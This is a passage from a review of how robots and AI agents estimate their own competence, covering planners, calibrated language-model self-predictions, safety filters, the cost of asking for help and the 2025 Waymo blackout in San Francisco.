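| Soup with a carrot that was not there: halted after a full search | GPT-5.5 | | 15% | 95% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | | 25% | 80% |

EAFG wrongly halted in only one of the 80 runs in which the robot could have made the soup. Its improvement over the new prompt suggests that a separate search phase helps, since both systems were allowed to explore and halt. Gemini still missed the pepper in many runs. It often found the salt on the left side of a cabinet and sometimes treated the whole cabinet as searched, although the pepper was on the right.

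The vision-language model, not the planner, determined when the robot stopped. The simulated robot also detected every visible object without error, so the experiment tested whether it looked in the right places. A real robot could open the fridge and fail to recognise the carrot.

### Predictions that do not come true

An explicit model predicts the result of each action, so a robot can compare the prediction with its sensor readings. For example, a 300-gram mug should lift when the robot pulls up with about 3 newtons. If the mug is glued to the counter, the robot can pull with more than 10 newtons without moving it, and can infer that its model of the mug is wrong.

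In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), a robot uses a quick statistical test during a task to compare its observations with its model's predictions, and it reassesses its chances of success when the difference is large. Suppose a model predicts that a delivery robot will cross a courtyard in 40 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, but the robot takes 60. A delay of four standard deviations would be very unlikely if the model were right, so the robot should stop relying on its original estimate for the rest of the route. Conlon and colleagues tested their method on a simulated delivery task.

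Quartey's system compares facts instead of measurements. In one simulated run, the robot had opened a door and was aligning a block when an adversary closed the door. The robot's updated list of facts no longer matched the plan, so the planner had the robot reopen the door before returning to the block.

These facts came from the same kind of network that generated the robot's movements. Across four versions, its predictions were 92% to 94% accurate in this simple two-dimensional simulation and 82% to 91% accurate in more realistic kitchen and coffee-making tasks.

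The robot also discovers a mismatch only after it has acted, and it may not be able to tell the cause. A drone that sinks at hover thrust could be in a downdraught or carrying a forgotten parcel.

### Estimating success before the attempt

A robot can use a model to simulate a whole task. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot ran 100 simulations of each navigation task before starting. A program compared the outcomes above a minimum acceptable reward with those below it, and converted the result into one of five levels of confidence, from "very bad" to "very good". A person working with the robot could then read, for example, that it had good confidence in reaching the goal.

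Such an estimate is only as accurate as the simulator. If 90 of 100 simulated runs succeed, the margin of error from chance is about six percentage points. Running 10,000 simulations would reduce it to 0.6 points. But if the simulator models the rubber pads as new when the real ones have worn smooth, extra runs will not correct the estimate.

Competence-aware systems use human feedback to learn how much a robot should do by itself. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) describes a planner that chooses each action together with a level of autonomy, such as acting alone or waiting for approval. The planner can choose only the levels that an autonomy profile allows for that action in that state. If a supervisor always approves crossing a quiet road but often refuses at a busy one, the robot can learn to ask only at the busy one.

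*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) tested this approach with a simulated campus delivery robot and a simulated self-driving car. The systems quickly learned to operate at their actual level of competence in almost all situations. The paper also proves that they eventually reach this level under standard convergence assumptions.

Such a system can only learn differences that its model represents. Suppose a robot opens 95% of push doors and 15% of pull doors, but its model has only one category, "door". If both types are equally common, the robot will learn a success rate of 55%, which is wrong for both. The paper leaves finding such missing features to future work.

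In assumption-alignment tracking, a robot tracks whether the assumptions behind its decisions hold, and uses the results to assess its proficiency before, during and after a task. For a navigation program, these assumptions might include an accurate map and wheels that do not slip. *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (Gautam, Whiting and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach, and *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) developed it further.

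Engineers first have to identify the assumptions. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen and Ahmed (2024) object that a sophisticated robot can depend on so many assumptions that it is very hard to list and check them all. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023) add a second estimate of whether the robot's first prediction is correct. One of the four features it uses is the average distance from the current situation to its nearest neighbours in the training data, so engineers again have to choose a distance measure that reflects what matters for the task.

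### Asking a language model

A language model may lack the information to judge whether a robot can do a task, although asking it would avoid much of this engineering. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that such models do not inherently contain a calibrated model of a particular robot's joints, gripper or workspace. For example, whether an arm can reach the top shelf depends on measurements that the language model may never have received. *PhysV2A* (2026) therefore uses a vision-language model only to provide constraints based on the meaning of the scene, and calculates from the robot's geometry what the arm can reach.

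Most of the evidence on how well language models predict their own success comes from coding and mathematics. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. All the models were overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail.

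In another experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine programming contracts in turn. Each contract paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and the researchers chose tasks that the model had an even chance of solving. All the models remained overconfident after repeated failures. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, became more selective and earned more.

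Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. Suppose a robot estimates a 70% chance of carrying a glass safely when the true chance is 40%. If breaking the glass is as bad as delivering it is good, the robot will try when it should decline.

Working on a task did not reliably improve the estimates. On 499 longer coding tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they progressed. Of the ten models tested, only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length before answering did no better than the others.

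Agents can also misjudge work they have already finished. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that Gemini predicted a success rate of 77% when the true rate was 22%. Adversarial prompting reduced the overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

Khaitan, Ortega and Arora (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model chose open problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. Its average estimate for 87 problems was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between estimate and outcome, was 0.351, whereas an estimate of 10% for every problem would have scored 0.093. Unsolved problems are an extreme test, and selecting those with high estimates makes overconfidence more likely. The model tended to give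 higher estimates to the problems it resolved, though.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) comes closer to robotics by testing small language models on simulated household tasks in ALFWorld. One model's stated confidence was good at distinguishing tasks it tended to complete from tasks it tended to fail (AUROC 0.884). It was worse at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task (0.651), and the number of steps taken so far was a better predictor (0.750). Keller and colleagues found a similar gap between tasks and attempts when they tested uncertainty scores for a VLA.

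None of these studies compared a language model's estimates with a planner's checks on the same physical robot. But they suggest that a robot should not attempt a risky task just because a language model predicts success with high confidence.

### A written description of the robot

A language model may do better if it receives facts about the robot. In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) use a robot's configuration files and running software to generate a text file describing its body, sensors and available commands. The file marks as unknown anything these sources do not establish. For a robot called TIAGo, it records that a completed gripper command shows only that the fingers moved as instructed. Whether the gripper is still holding the object is unknown, because the robot has no sensor to detect this.

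A language-model agent then compares each request with this file, the software currently running, and a map of detected objects. If the evidence does not support the request, the agent records it as blocked. KnowNo, by contrast, assumes the robot's abilities without checking them.

Guarino and colleagues tested whether the file helped an agent write a program for putting a drink can on a sofa. With the file, the agent had a working program after 50 minutes, and 4 of its 10 grasp attempts succeeded. Without it, the agent had no working program after 110 minutes, and all 19 grasp attempts failed. But they ran this comparison only once, in simulation, and did not measure how often the agent correctly blocked requests.

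End-to-end policies can also learn to refuse some impossible requests without a planner. In *RationalVLA*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a VLA that can reject infeasible commands. They tested it on a mixture of new instructions that the robot could follow and defective ones that it should reject, and report a success rate 14.5% higher than leading existing systems. But whether a policy refuses an unfamiliar kind of impossible request probably depends on its training data, whereas a planner can calculate an arm's reach without any examples of failure.

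### Confident plans for an incomplete world

Planners commonly treat every fact missing from their description of the world as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. If a network fails to detect a wine glass behind the kettle, the planner may choose a path through the glass and find no collisions. The calculation is correct for the objects in the description, so its result does not indicate any uncertainty.

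Quartey notes that a plan is correct only relative to its goal, its links between words and objects, and its descriptions of actions. He also warns that failing to detect a book is not evidence that there is no book, but it is some evidence if the detector usually finds books, as in the cupboard example. A planner that stores each fact only as true or false cannot represent how strong that evidence is.

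A missing predicate can be just as harmful. If a model has no predicate for temperature, a planner may have the robot put a hot pan on a plastic tray because every precondition in the model holds. TiPToP's planner rarely caused its failures, so being unable to find a plan would have been a poor warning of most of them.

Errors in the description can also make a robot seem to have limits it doesn't have. A convex hull around a mug closes the hole in its handle. A planner using the hull could then prove that no finger fits through the handle, even though one fits through the real handle.

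A robot can make such mistakes even when its different parts are consistent with one another. Quartey points out that one wrong link between a word and an object can affect the goal, the movement and the updated map at once. If a robot mistakes a metal bowl for the plastic one, its goal, movement and map can all be consistent with having put the right bowl in the microwave. Quartey suggests testing robots on tasks with deliberately omitted objects and hidden conditions, to see whether they can recognise that their model is inadequate.

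### Learned world models

A learned world model may represent things that engineers left out of a hand-written one, but it can also make confident mistakes about unfamiliar situations. V-JEPA 2-AC's predictor produces an outcome for any movement, even if nothing similar appeared in its training. If the arm cannot reach the goal, one movement still has the smallest predicted mismatch with the goal, so the robot will carry it out instead of reporting that the task is impossible. An engineer could set a maximum mismatch, but the mismatch might also be large because the goal is several steps away or the lighting has changed.

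Several world models can make different predictions about an unfamiliar action, as in PETS, but they can also make the same mistake. *Calibrating World Action Models* (2026) instead trains a separate estimator to predict whether the robot will succeed. The estimator uses the internal features of a model that generates both video predictions and actions, and it does not change those actions. It resembles the monitors that learn from a VLA's features, so it may also be less accurate on tasks missing from its training.

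### Requests that a planner can and cannot rule out

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) divides the situations in which a robot should decline an instruction into eight categories. The table applies five of them to a kitchen robot with a planner.

| Category | Example | What the planner can detect | How it can miss the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical infeasibility | Put the stockpot in the narrow drawer | No placement fits | The estimated shape of the pot is too small |
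| Missing capability | Check whether the milk smells sour | No operator provides the answer | A language model changes the goal to "milk on counter" |
| Contradictory instructions | Put the mug on the shelf and leave it on the counter | No state satisfies both goals | The translation drops one of the goals |
| False premise | Put away the red mug, when there isn't one | No object matches | A network labels an orange mug "red" |
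| Subjective intent | Use the nicest mug | Nothing, without a predicate for the user's taste | A language model chooses a mug without asking |

In the first four rows, the planner can detect the problem only if the networks describe the scene and the request correctly. For the nicest mug, the robot has to recognise before planning starts that it needs to ask.

A reasonable request can also pass every check and still fail, as when the mug covered in washing-up liquid slipped and TIAGo's gripper could not detect the slip.

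## What should a robot do when it reaches its limits?

A robot's prediction that it will drop a wet mug is useful only if the robot has a better option, such as drying the mug, leaving it alone or calling someone. Doing nothing also has consequences. Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot must always choose an action, even when a monitor indicates that one of its networks may have become unreliable. Engineers therefore have to design the monitor together with the fallbacks that replace the robot's normal behaviour after an alarm.

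### What each fallback needs

| Fallback | Kitchen example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Hold the mug still above the counter | A position in which nothing gets worse while the robot waits |
| Retreat to a safe state | Put the mug back on the counter | A safe state within reach and a reliable way to get there |
| Gather information | Move the camera to see behind the kettle | Time, and a question that another look can answer |
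| Switch to a simpler controller | Move slowly along a path computed from geometry | A controller that does not depend on the faulty part |
| Ask a person | Send the owner a picture | Someone who answers in time and knows the answer |
| Collect data and retrain | Record the slip and practise later | Relevant data and a safe place to practise |

The right fallback depends on what caused the alarm. If the camera lens has fogged up, neither moving the camera nor switching to a simpler controller that uses the same images will help. Retraining may help with future mugs, but not with the one already in the gripper.

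Stopping is not always safe for a robot. If a drone switches off its motors 20 metres up, it hits the ground two seconds later at about 70 km/h, ignoring air resistance. Hovering avoids the fall but drains the battery, and the drone needs working sensors to stay in one place. It could land instead, but Sinha and colleagues warn that a drone with limited sensing might land on a busy road. They want engineers to verify that a fallback adds no hazards of its own, and they say this problem is understudied for robots as complex as their imaginary delivery drone.

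A robot can also take precautions before it reaches its limits, so that its fallbacks stay safe. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone avoid aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data. Similarly, an arm could carry an unfamiliar glass slowly and just above the counter, where stopping or letting go would do little harm.

### Handing over to a trusted controller

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed Simplex, an arrangement for using a controller that nobody can fully verify. That controller, which could be a trained policy, normally runs the robot. Engineers supply a second, simple controller that they have verified for a limited range of situations. A switching program hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the robot safe.

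Suppose a delivery robot drives down a corridor at 2 m/s, and its trusted controller can only brake, at 2 m/s². The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), or 1 metre. If the switching program checks for obstacles every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before it brakes, so the program has to switch to the trusted controller when an obstacle is still 1.2 metres away. If braking starts at 0.8 metres, the robot hits the obstacle at about 0.9 m/s. The policy might have steered round the obstacle, but there is no guarantee that it would.

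The engineers need an accurate model of the brakes, but they don't have to verify the policy. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so switching at 1.2 metres is too late. The robot also has to detect the obstacle. Because the program must switch early, it will sometimes interrupt a policy that would have succeeded.

### Filters for unavoidable failures

A safety filter checks each action that a policy proposes and replaces it if it would lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. One way to find such states is Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. Let *ℓ*(*z*) be the safety margin in state *z*, which is negative if the robot has already failed. Leaving out a discount for the distant future, the safety value of a state is

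*V*(*z*) = min{*ℓ*(*z*), maxₐ *V*(*z*′)}

where *z*′ is the state after action *a*. *V* is the smallest margin that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose a wine glass stands near the edge of a shelf with a margin of 3. Steadying the glass leads to a state with a value of 2, and pushing it leads to one with a value of −1. The current value is therefore 2. If the policy proposes the push, the filter replaces it with the steadying movement, because after the push nothing could save the glass.

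A robot that works from camera images can compute *V* with a learned world model, but the result is only as good as the model's predictions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives a simulated example in which a car must stay out of a region that no car entered in the training data. The world model predicted that a car driving into the region would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car enter.

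Their filter, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. Several networks predict the next state, and a program computes their disagreement *u*, much as the entropy decomposition does for an ensemble of classifiers. It then replaces the safety margin with

min{*ℓ*(*z*), *κ*(*ε* − *u*)}

where *κ* is a positive scaling factor. If *u* exceeds the threshold *ε*, the margin becomes negative, and the filter steers away from the action as if it would break the glass. Conformal prediction sets *ε* from held-out recordings of familiar situations.

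The disagreement has to be measured for the state and action together, because a world model can predict a familiar-looking state even when the action is unfamiliar. In a test with the simulated car, where the training data contained no failures, a filter that measured only how familiar the predicted state was recognised 56% of the unsafe states, compared with 95% for UNISafe. When the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, UNISafe recognised only 43%.

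In a harder simulation, a Franka arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. The researchers ran 1,000 attempts with each filter. LatentSafe is an earlier filter that avoids only the failures its world model predicts.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
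| LatentSafe | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate, but it replaced more than a third of the policy's actions. The version in the last row did not separate ignorance from chance, so it also avoided actions whose results only varied by chance. It failed slightly less often but left more than a quarter of the attempts unfinished. The failure rate alone is a poor measure of a filter, because a filter that never let the arm touch the blocks would have a failure rate of zero.

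Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real arm playing Jenga, after training it on 720 recordings, only 90 of which showed failures. A person controlling the arm remotely could tilt and pull blocks freely, but the filter intervened when erratic movements endangered the tower. When the researchers replayed 50 sequences of movements that had made the tower collapse, it collapsed less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe.

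The conformal threshold limits false alarms in familiar situations but does not guarantee a failure rate. UNISafe also assumes that the robot starts in a safe, familiar state and that nothing unexpected disturbs it, such as a child bumping into the table. Even a familiar prediction can be wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses this with a filter that compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. As the errors grow, the filter checks a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest safety value among them. This makes the robot more cautious after a wrong prediction, which helps only if the first mistake wasn't serious.

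### The cost of asking

Asking a person is worthwhile if the expected loss from acting alone is greater than the cost of asking:

*pC* > *A*

Here *p* is the probability of failure, *C* is the cost of failure and *A* is the cost of asking. Suppose a robot has a 20% chance of breaking a $20 glass, and interrupting the owner costs the equivalent of $1. The expected loss, *pC*, is $4, which is more than $1, so the robot should ask. If the chance of breaking the glass were 2%, the expected loss would be 40 cents, and the robot should carry on.

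This rule assumes that the person answers immediately and is always right. If the robot still fails with probability *q* after getting an answer, and each minute of a wait of *T* minutes costs *w*, it should ask only if

*pC* > *A* + *wT* + *qC*

The next table uses the same glass. The slow helper takes ten minutes, at 20 cents a minute, and the unreliable helper's advice leaves a 10% chance of breaking the glass.

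| Helper | Cost of acting alone | Cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick and reliable | $4 | $1 | Ask |
| Quick but unreliable | $4 | $3 | Ask |
| Slow but reliable | $4 | $3 | Ask |
| Slow and unreliable | $4 | $5 | Act alone |

A robot usually has other options too, such as leaving the glass on the counter. If the inconvenience of leaving it there costs only $2, that is the best choice in every row except the first.

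An overconfident robot will underestimate *p*, its chance of failure, and ask too rarely. KnowNo's calibrated requests for help limit the average error rate, but that rate counts a broken glass and a misplaced spoon equally. The rule for comparing the costs of failing and asking is hard to apply when the harm would be severe. If a failure costs a million dollars and a question costs one, the robot should ask whenever *p* is above one in a million, but a few hundred test attempts can't establish probabilities that small.

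### The San Francisco blackout

Waiting for help can suddenly do more harm when many robots share the same helpers. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, including its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis drive themselves but contact a remote team when they are uncertain how to proceed. The team sends advice and does not take over the driving, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

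According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage, the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars on the road. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and returned them to its depots in waves.

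San Francisco's county transportation authority, the SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Waymo's account does not give a number. Axios had put the company's San Francisco fleet at about 1,000, so the SFCTA's figure may count some cars more than once or include cars from nearby cities. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

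Some outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo blames the backlog, but outsiders have little data to check this. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that at a hearing in January, the company declined to tell California regulators how many cars had stalled or when, citing trade secrets.

### When a whole fleet is unsure at once

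On a normal day, one car might stop for a badly parked van and another for a burst pipe. These events are nearly independent, so the total number of requests stays close to its average. Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute, and 70 assistants each take a minute to answer. There will be about 30 requests a minute, and hardly ever more than 50, so the cars rarely wait. (These rates are invented, because Waymo does not publish the real ones.)

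Now suppose a blackout makes 1,000 of the cars ask for help within five minutes, while the others carry on as before. In those five minutes, 1,100 requests arrive and the assistants answer 350. The remaining 750 will take them nearly 11 minutes, during which more cars join the queue. Each car and assistant is as reliable as before, but the cars' uncertainty has become correlated because they all run the same software and face the same unusual situation.

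Tests of individual robots would not reveal this problem, because a monitor may have an acceptable average false-alarm rate and still raise all its false alarms on the same evening. Each request for help then also delays every car behind it in the queue. A car that does not account for this delay will ask too often when help is scarcest.

The order in which staff answer requests for help also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets may have required freeing particular cars first. He suggests that this is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent, and that handling the queue poorly can cause longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

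### Where a car is allowed to give up

The driving standard SAE J3016 defines an operational design domain as the set of conditions that an automated driving system is designed to handle, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. It also defines a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. A level 4 system has to reach this state by itself, while a level 3 system can rely on a person to take over.

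An operational design domain is easier to check than a training distribution because people write it down. For a kitchen robot, it might include dry mugs under half a kilogram, on a counter, with the lights on. But a robot can be inside its domain without being confident or competent. Waymo designed its cars to cross dark signals, yet some stopped to request help. A list of conditions for one car also doesn't show how many others will need help at the same time.

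Stopping in a traffic lane may not count as a minimal risk condition. Smith says level 3 is arguably the more appropriate classification for a car that waits for remote help by pausing in an active lane, where a human driver would not. He has been pushing for the standard to set a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. The office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that several companies' cars are often designed to reach such a condition, typically at the side of the road, if they can't contact an assistant in time. The car must then get to the roadside without advice, which is hard in a gridlocked street.

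### Remote staff and new rules

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the latest published staffing figures. On 17 February 2026, the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they work from Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a US-based team for crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car. The typical one-way signal delay is 150 milliseconds within the US and 250 milliseconds from abroad. During the blackout, cars stood still for two minutes or more, so waiting for an assistant delayed them far more than the signal did.

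Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need help, and all of them refused to answer. The office also reports that federal investigators found a Waymo car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The car did not reject the advice, although Waymo says its cars can.

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This should reduce the number of requests, but it also relies more on the cars' own judgement. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show how well that will work, because Waymo has not said how many involved a check. The SFCTA reports that Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and now sorts problems by priority. At a city hearing in March, the company would not disclose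 the ratio of remote staff to cars or say when it would have more capacity.

California has also tightened its rules. A 2024 law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to set up a hotline on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. In April, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted regulations that also let local officials keep driverless cars out of emergency areas, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*. Under the regulations, companies must report immobilised vehicles, remote staff must meet licensing and training standards, and the department can limit fleet size, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The power to limit fleet size partly addresses the concerns of robotics experts Philip Koopman and Missy Cummings, who called for extra permit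 requirements for large fleets in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

Three days after the hotline deadline, Waymo's cars got stuck again. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes how more than 30 of them spent hours blocking the only parking area for the Fourth of July fireworks, while others stopped in traffic lanes. The traffic lights were working this time, so information about power cuts would not have helped, but many cars again met the same unusual conditions at once, namely large crowds and heavy traffic. Lurie wants companies to prove that their cars can cope with major events before deploying them. Pho's *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (2026) reports that on 28 July, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards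 to stop robotaxis from obstructing emergency services.

### Remote help at home

Home robots may depend on remote staff too. Market Business News reports that 1X's humanoid robot NEO will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. 1X has said that US deliveries start in 2026.

Scheduling help makes demand easier to predict than it was for Waymo, and a robot that can't fold a fitted sheet can usually wait for an appointment. But it can't wait if a glass starts slipping while it is washing up, so it still needs a safe way to stop or put things down. Remote help also reduces privacy, since a stranger may see inside the home, so owners need to know when someone is connected and what the robot records.

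Many home robots could also become uncertain at the same time. If a software update made thousands of them worse at recognising glass, they might all ask for help that evening. Most could put the glass down and wait, which would give the company more time to respond than it would have with a car stopped in an intersection.

### Practising afterwards

A robot will keep asking the same questions unless someone uses its failures to improve it. One method is to collect new demonstrations where the robot is uncertain, but people have to provide them. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the robot instead practises mostly by itself. A vision-language model identifies which tasks on a fixed list are possible given the current state of the table, and selects those with low recent success rates more often. If three possible tasks have success rates of 90%, 50% and 20%,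 the robot practises them 7%, 36% and 57% of the time.

After each attempt, the model compares images from before and after to judge whether the attempt succeeded. The robot does not reset the table between attempts, so if a cube is left in a bowl, the next task can be to take it out. A small network learns to correct the movements of π0.5, whose own weights stay the same. Across eight real tasks, the success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%.

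The method only improves the robot's performance on tasks it can already do some of the time, and cannot add new tasks. It also still depends on people. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, someone had to rearrange the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes.
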